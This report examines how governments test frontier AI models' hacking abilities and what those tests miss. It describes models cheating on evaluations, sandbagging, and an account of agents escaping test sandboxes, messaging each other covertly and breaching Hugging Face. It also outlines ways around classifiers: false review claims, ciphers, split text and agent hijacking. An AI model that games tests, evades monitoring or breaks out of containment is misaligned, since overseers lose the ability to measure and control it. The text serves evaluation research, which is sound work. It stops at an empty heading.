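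Britain's AI Security Institute sorts its tasks into levels, from "technical non-expert" up to "expert". In late 2024, o1 solved only 36% of the apprentice tasks, which are much easier than the expert ones. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the institute found that Mythos Preview solved expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text, often short words, that the model reads or writes).

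A capture-the-flag task tests a single skill and always has a solution. A model that knows there is a flag can keep looking until it finds one, whereas an attacker on a real network may find nothing to exploit. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved towards simulated networks because capture-the-flag tasks lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders who monitor their systems.

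### Time horizons

Scores on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, because 73% on a hard set may reflect more skill than 95% on an easy one. A time horizon deals with this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it would take a person. The institute estimates how long each task would take an expert, measures how often a model solves tasks of each length, and calculates the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

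AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives that length as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is how long a human expert would need, and the model might take much more or less time.

The success rate behind a time horizon matters as much as its length. If a model solves 80% of 16-minute tasks but only half of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 minutes at 80% reliability and one hour at 50%. Reporting only the one-hour figure makes the model seem nearly four times as capable as the 16-minute figure would.

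In November 2025 the institute estimated that the leading models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which means growth of about 5.9-fold a year. Starting from a time horizon of 16 minutes, models would reach about two hours after two years at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster rate.

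The faster estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When the institute left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's measurements of software engineering, a broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

The human times are less reliable. The institute timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, the models' horizons are too high as well.

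By May 2026 the test was too easy to measure the limits of the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once the institute lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours, so the results can't show how much longer a task these models could solve. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but the institute couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

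### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Many capture-the-flag tasks require a model to find a weakness and then use it. Exploit-development benchmarks test only the second step. On ExploitBench, the model receives a known vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit for it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American and British institutes used this benchmark in a joint assessment in July 2026. The top American models averaged 76.2% overall and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

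Turning a flaw into an exploit takes a lot of work. Suppose a program mishandles its memory when it opens a damaged picture. A picture that crashes the program proves the flaw is real, but it only annoys the user. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to control what the program writes into its memory, then use that control to run commands. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls these steps a "capability ladder". A model that gets halfway scores higher than one that never starts, though both would fail a pass-or-fail test.

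The paper contrasts this with CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, where the model only has to trigger the flaw. Even a fuzzer, a program that feeds random input to software until something breaks, can trigger a bug, so a high score on CyberGym is weak evidence that a model can write exploits. The best score the paper cites is 20%, but OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, which leaves little room for higher scores.

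How many vulnerabilities a model finds also depends on what the tester gives it access to. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. But it did worse without the running system than without the code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

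The most realistic test of exploit writing uses current products with no planted flaw. Irregular does this in a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
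|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so Irregular did not predict very well which challenges the models would find difficult. The zeros in the last row are probably more meaningful. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

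During testing, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second exploit to get through it.

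Irregular did this work with OpenAI and thanks the company warmly, so it is less independent than a government institute. But it published the failures as well as the successes.

### Spring 2026: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services with security weaknesses. The model gets a goal, such as retrieving protected data, and works towards it alone over many steps. If it gets lost or breaks something, it has to recover.

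The Last Ones is a range that imitates a 32-step attack on a company. The British institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal login details, move from machine to machine, take programs apart to see how they work, and finally reach a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup with a standard agent, the hacking tools of Kali Linux (an operating system made for security testing), and budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The 32 steps form nine milestones, so testers can also measure how far a failed attempt got.

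Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment, so its failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack a power plant.

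A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish the attack about one time in thirty. At 96.3% it would finish three times in ten, and at 98.4% six times in ten. In real attacks the model can retry a failed step, so it can finish with lower reliability than this, but the calculation helps to explain how models went from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

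### How much can ten attempts prove?

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how rough. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

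For 3 successes in 10, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula is useless for a model that never failed, because it puts the success rate at exactly 100% with no uncertainty.

| Successes | Example | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Any model that fails ten times | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, first checkpoint | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, later checkpoint | 31–83% |
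| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap a lot. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more successes over a third of the time by chance. Three extra successes were therefore too few to conclude in May that the model's hacking ability had doubled. However, only the later checkpoint finished the Cooling Tower range, which makes a real improvement more believable.

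A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of more than one in four. That matters to a government because a criminal can try again. If a model succeeds three times in ten, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success, as long as the attempts are independent and the target doesn't notice the first few.

More runs would narrow the intervals, but they take time and money. In one exercise, the AI Security Institute did 122 runs of seven models across two ranges, or about nine runs per model on each range. The intervals also reflect only the variation between repeated attempts on one network, so a model that succeeds in all 12 attempts on that network may still do badly on another.

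### How the Astra models solved Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a British range that imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier British ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route that the institute planted for models to find.

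The network had separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research divisions, so breaking into one did not open the others. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and software on each machine looked for attacks. The models started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They had to recover the scrambled password, or hash, of the research division's main administrator account.

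The institute gave the models this goal but no directions. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is the most worrying part of the result, because a defender who has blocked every known attack is still exposed to new ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth run short. The newer model was also much cheaper:

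| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to solve | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Newspapers focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months the institute had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) argues that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human hackers to attack the same network, and the published results include no such attempt.

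The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released it. The testers must have done several of the twelve runs at once, because runs of the reported lengths would not fit into four days one after another. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale, and the institute said its test results supported that rating. OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards.

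Two features of the test made the models' work easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected services directly, when they were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a network from a position close to the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from the internet. The institute plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version of the test.

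The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. Its absence may have helped the models a great deal, because attackers who move through Windows networks rely heavily on stolen login secrets.

Zero Energy differed from a real company in some ways that could have made it either easier or harder to attack. It was small, with no cloud services, staff or forgotten old computers. A real network offers more ways in, including employees who click on malicious links, but it is also larger and more confusing.

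None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. An infrastructure error that helped every model can't account for a difference between models. The institute notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed Sol's result, but the gap between the two generations is still striking.

There is no good comparison with other developers yet. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June 2026, did not complete Zero Energy. Mythos 5 finished Doing Life, a newer and easier range, in 2 of 10 attempts, about as well as an open-weight Chinese model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Mythos 5 was five months older than GPT-6.2 Astra and only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks,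 according to Epoch AI. AISI has published no Zero Energy score for Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, so Mythos 5's failure on Zero Energy does not prove that OpenAI is ahead.

### Which tests can still tell models apart?

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. By December 2026 this was true of much of the older equipment:

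| Test | Best result reported above or by Irregular | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's six longest individual tasks | 100%, Mythos Preview | None |
| Irregular's single tasks: network attack | 100%, GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Irregular's single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 100%, GPT-6 Astra | None |
| CyberGym | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Little |
| Zero Energy | 12 of 12, GPT-6.2 Astra | None for the Astra models |
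| CyScenarioBench | 59%, GPT-6 Astra | Some |
| Irregular's single tasks: evasion | 52%, GPT-6 Astra | Plenty |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226, GPT-6 Astra | Plenty |

Models are quickly nearing the limit of what CyScenarioBench can measure. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs in the spring, and GPT-6 Astra has now solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. FrontierCyber should remain useful for longer because it uses real products, which keep changing, and no model has solved any of its elite challenges.

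A saturated range can still help compare models. The Zero Energy range separates the Astra models from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost of a successful run separates the Astra models from each other. If an attack gets 60% cheaper in one model generation, that matters to defenders even if the success rate stays at 100%. But a government that wants to know whether next year's models are better than GPT-6.2 Astra needs a harder network, and Zero Energy took five months to build.

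### What active defenders would add

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute was cautious about drawing conclusions about well-defended systems. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect machines.

Whether a range has defenders could change the result a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours on Zero Energy, and a company with security staff on duty all night might notice an intruder well before then. For a company where nobody monitors the network, an undefended range is a fairly realistic test.

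The best published evidence on defended ranges comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which set AI attackers against AI defenders. Depending on the scenario, the attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. In one military scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

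Those attackers predate the Astra models, and a defender that stops them may not stop a newer generation. The study also found that monitoring mattered most, and many organisations do very little of it. Still, the study gives good reason to expect lower success rates on an actively defended network than on undefended ranges.

Irregular's evasion tasks also suggest that models have improved faster at breaking in than at hiding. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra, the newer model, was far better at nearly everything else. The evidence is thin, since Irregular's whole set of single tasks has only 22 challenges.

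The institute says its future ranges will include active monitoring and real-time incident response. Scoring would have to change too. An attempt should count as a failure once the defenders shut the model out, but testers should also record how long the model went unnoticed and how much it took in that time, because a model caught before it takes over the network may already have stolen the company's research files.

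## What can these tests detect, and what do they miss?

Government tests are good at detecting large jumps in ability. In late 2024, o1 solved about a third of the apprentice-level tasks set by Britain's AISI. Two years later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every run. The size of each step in between is debatable, but ordinary testing error could not produce a change that big. AISI found rapid growth in hacking ability across different models, methods and outside data, though it is unsure of the rate.

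The tests are also good for comparing models. AISI runs every model in its time-horizon suite with the same simple agent and token limit. The scores therefore understate what the models can do, but they are comparable. Private tasks work better for this than public ones, because a model can't have seen the answers in training or look them up during the test. Government testers can compare unreleased models from rival companies, which the companies can't do themselves.

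### The flaws that testers found in 2025

Testing has also led to repairs. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described flaws that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

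CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released version. The flaws it found had therefore already reached customers, and a review that stopped on launch day would have missed them.

AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 it attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI closed gaps that let harmful material through unchecked, corrected how it enforced some policies, and gave some of its classifiers more training. (A classifier is a program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model.)

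Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers got past early versions by falsely claiming a person had reviewed the material. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-review trick and improved its detection of disguised text. One universal jailbreak, a method that works for many requests, revealed a weakness so general that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards.

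In both cases the testers had help that no criminal would have. Anthropic showed them its classifiers' scores as they worked. OpenAI let AISI read the written reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off account bans. The testers could find more flaws this way, but a real attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of them. OpenAI reports that by the end of testing, AISI believed anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

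The companies wrote these accounts and had an obvious reason to pick flaws they had already fixed, though NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements. A list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. But each repair is a definite gain, and the testers can check it by repeating the attack. They have no equally simple way to check a measurement of hacking ability.

### Low scores from weak elicitation

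Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools, enough computing power or further training. If testers do it badly, a capable model gets a low score.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a software setting caused GPT-5.4 to score 0.3% on SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions about security. The benchmark's software limited each answer to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every question produced an error message instead of an answer. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and counted the few that happened to match the correct answers. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

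Most testers would look for a fault if a model scored 0.3% on multiple-choice questions. They would be much more likely to miss a fault that cut a hacking score from 60% to 40%, because 40% is believable.

Small computing budgets are a more common cause of low scores. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its time-horizon tasks. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Its cyber ranges have allowed 40 times as many tokens, and AISI thinks scores would probably keep rising with even more.

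Other studies differ on how much a larger budget helps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose unevenly with the money and tokens spent, but that spending more brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in a joint exercise on testing AI agents, a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's Cybench results. The success rate had barely reached 5% after 150,000 tokens.

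These results are probably compatible. A model that can't get started on a task won't get far with more time, but one that can nearly finish may recover from its mistakes if it has longer. AISI also found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a limit that made little difference to a 2024 model could hide much of a 2026 model's ability. Testers can guard against this by raising the budget until the score stops rising. If they run out of money first, they should report the score as a minimum.

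Further training is another form of elicitation that testers often skip. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses an open-weight coding model from Meta. It says a fuller test of hacking ability would include malicious fine-tuning, or training the model to attack, and leaves that for future reports. The omission matters more for an open-weight model than a closed one because anyone who downloads the weights can do the training.

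### A checkpoint that differs from the product

Even careful test results may not apply to a later version of the same model. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview was out of date within weeks, when a later checkpoint finished the Cooling Tower range. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new model release.

Safeguards can change even faster than models. In 2025, OpenAI was revising its safeguards while AISI attacked them, so each finding applied to a system that OpenAI was about to replace. Joint work to fix safeguards should produce such changes, but the findings are then a poor guide to the final product unless someone repeats the tests.

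A report should therefore identify the checkpoint, safeguards, tools and computing budget. But NIST observes that many AI evaluators don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning, unprompted, that it was in an alignment test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites this case and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted its behaviour to tests.

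A model can usually recognise a hacking test easily, since a capture-the-flag task includes an instruction to find a flag. This is a problem if the model behaves differently from how it would in real use. It might deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging, or look for a way to cheat.

Experiments have produced evidence of sandbagging. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In a related test, OpenAI's o3 answered questions about dangerous subjects after learning that a good result might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge.

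These experiments show that models can sandbag, but they don't measure how often models do so in a government hacking test, where testers would have no reason to mention such consequences. A model might still infer them, because much public writing explains what governments do with test results.

Developers have begun to check whether evaluation awareness affects their results, though their conclusions can be quite weak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's own assessment, concludes that its evaluation results are "not blatantly undermined by evaluation-awareness". This doesn't rule out a subtle effect. The statement also comes from the report's assessment of loss of control, so it isn't specific to the hacking tests.

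Testers could look for sandbagging by checking for odd patterns, such as a model that solves most expert tasks but fails many easy ones. They could also train the model on a few worked examples and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. Neither check is conclusive, because models have uneven abilities even without sandbagging, and training can teach new skills.

### Models that cheat

Cheating usually makes a model seem more capable than it is. In a research post that CAISI published in November 2025, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built the task. They used an AI tool to search CAISI's old test logs and found two main kinds of cheating.

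In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer. On Cybench, models searched the internet for flags and for walkthroughs that other people had written. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, for example, models were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

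| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to matter when a government is looking for a large jump. Even on CVE-Bench, removing the known cheating would lower a score of 50% only to about 45%. But a five-point difference could easily change which of two similar models scores higher. NIST points out that cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of their instructions.

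Attempts to cheat are much more common than these successes. In July 2026 the British institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all tried to cheat in its hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer.

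UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an especially persistent attempt to cheat on a task that the testers had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

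If the model's attempt to break into the government testing system had worked, its score would have been wrong, because it would not have solved the task. But a model that can break into such a system is certainly good at hacking. Testers should therefore exclude such a run from the score and report it separately.

It isn't clear whether cheating gets worse as models improve. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that only cheating could succeed. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases and that more capable models generally cheated more. UK AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. Its comparison covered only five models, so it could easily have missed a moderate link.

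Evaluators can't reliably catch cheating by asking the model about it. The British institute found that models often failed to mention their attempts to cheat and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without reasoning about it. In some cases, the reasoning covered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

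The remaining evidence is the logs of what the model did. There are many of them, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of logs contained successful cheating, the Cybench rate, someone who read 100 at random would have a 74% chance of seeing none. AI tools can search every log, though they also miss cases. The British institute combines such a tool with human review and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

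The checking takes time, which is scarce before a release. At worst, cheating can make a result unusable. The British institute reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a person can do with the model's help

Most hacking tests have the model work alone. But many attackers will work with a model, and together they may be able to do things that neither could do alone.

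Suppose an attack has five steps. A model can do all but the third, and a novice can do only the third. Alone, each would fail every test of the full attack, but together they could finish it. Researchers call the improvement a model makes to a person's performance "uplift".

The usual way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit people with similar skills, give a random half of them access to the model, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* announced a first public draft of guidance for such studies, numbered SP 2400-801. (SI stands for "super intelligence".) Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so any final version is months away.

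Biology has more of these studies than hacking does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared four groups on computer-based tasks: experts, novices without AI, models alone, and novices with models. Comparing the two novice groups measures uplift. Comparing models alone with novices who used them shows how well a test of the model alone predicts what people will do with it.

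*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one 2026 biology study of 57 novices, models made participants 4.16 times as accurate. Most older studies, including a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. Models have improved since then, but the tasks and participants also differed, so the larger effect can't be attributed entirely to better models.

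Small trials can also miss a large effect. Suppose 10% of novices can break into a test network unaided and 30% can with a model's help. A trial with 30 people in each group would detect this difference at most about half the time, by the usual statistical standard. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 62 people in each group.

Recruiting, training and supervising 124 people within a 30-day test window would be very hard unless the government had volunteers ready. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the methodological problems of these trials.

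Published evidence on how much AI helps people hack can be very thin. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one novice used an AI hacking agent on a rebuilt version of a competition that 29 people had entered the year before. The novice worked with the agent for almost a year, so the researchers could observe in detail how someone learns to use it. But one person's results can't show how much the agent would help novices in general, because that person may have been unusually talented or persistent.

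### What ten failures can rule out

Even with perfect tools and an honest model, testers can miss an ability that works only occasionally. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 3% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So a test of ten runs would show no successes 74% of the time. An attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

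1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The testers would probably report that the model couldn't break in, and the attacker would almost certainly get in.

The same reasoning shows how high the true success rate could be after a run of failures. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

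| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 99 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

(The Wilson interval used earlier gives 28% for ten failures because it is an approximation that allows for error in both directions.)

No number of failed runs can show that a model's success rate is zero. Even if 299 runs all fail, the rate could still be 1%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting in.

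The attempts may not be independent, though. Suppose the 3% is an average over many companies, and the model always breaks into three of every hundred networks and never into the rest. An attacker who tried one network 100 times would gain nothing from the extra attempts, but one who tried 100 different companies could expect to get into about three. Testers would learn nothing new by repeating a test on the same range, so they would need more networks. This is one reason to report what a score averages over. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST found that common practice often relies on unstated assumptions and mixes up different measures of performance.

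A failed test is also stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers are better at drawing that ability out. Suppose a model is initially judged equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If the testers' method would reveal the ability in only 3% of runs if the model has it, ten failures lower the probability that it does from 50% to about 42%. If the method would reveal it in half of runs, ten failures lower the probability to about 0.1%.

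*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) develops this argument and recommends a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Testers first measure how often their method reveals the ability in that model. According to the paper, almost no evaluations report this rate, and without it nobody can say how strongly a negative result suggests that a model lacks the ability. The paper also warns that a method is useless if it gives positive results just as often for models that lack the ability. A hacking task that any model can pass by crashing the server has this problem.

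The Astra models' successes on the Zero Energy range serve as a rough positive control. They show that the range was solvable and the equipment worked, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there more informative, but they don't show that the prompts and tools suited Sol equally well.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If a model breaks into a network once, and the log shows that it didn't cheat, it can break into that network under those conditions. If it fails, the cause might be a lack of ability, a small budget, a bad tool, sandbagging or bad luck.

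Governments can narrow this gap, though not eliminate it, for example by leaving a margin for error. Suppose officials want extra safeguards on any model that can break into a certain network more than 10% of the time. They should compare that limit with the highest plausible success rate, not the observed one. Ten straight failures wouldn't clear the model, because a 26% success rate would still be plausible, but 29 straight failures would.

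More runs are often affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15 hours. At those rates, 99 runs would cost less than $17,000 and take about a week with ten running at once. Failed runs might cost more if the model keeps going until its budget runs out, but even several times that amount is small for a government.

Better elicitation is harder to get because it depends on skilled people. Testers can still check how far the model got. A model that never gets past the fifth of 32 steps is much less worrying than one that regularly reaches the thirtieth, though both score zero on completed attacks. If a model gets stuck near the end, testers can give it better tools or a hint and see whether it finishes. They can't try tools that nobody has built yet, so a model that failed in September may need another test when a better attack harness appears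 in March.

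## What harm can occur before the tests or after release?

A 30-day test covers a model only as it was during those 30 days. The developer has usually been running the model for weeks or months before the test, and customers will use it for months afterwards. Problems occurred in both periods in 2026.

Before release, developers train the model, set it hacking tasks and often use it in their own research, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask about a model still in development, but the government's 30 days of access are counted back from the date the developer releases the model to partners, and a model that a company never plans to release has no such date.

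### The Hugging Face breach

An unreleased model of that kind caused the most serious incident disclosed so far. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal hacking tests, AI agents escaped their isolated test computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

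The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke in using stolen logins and previously unknown flaws.

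Much of this effort did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the flag, but some had read online that the scoring program also checked how a model found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had early warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' heavy use knocked out the shared service, and the security team rebuilt it without realising what the messages meant. OpenAI then restarted the tests. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

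OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a follow-up experiment, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A model can therefore be much more dangerous in a test with reduced safeguards than in ordinary use.

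The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in late July. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach with its refusals reduced, days after officials had cleared it for a broad launch. That clearance concerned the version customers would use, so it was no evidence of how safely OpenAI was running the model internally.

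### Anthropic's incidents

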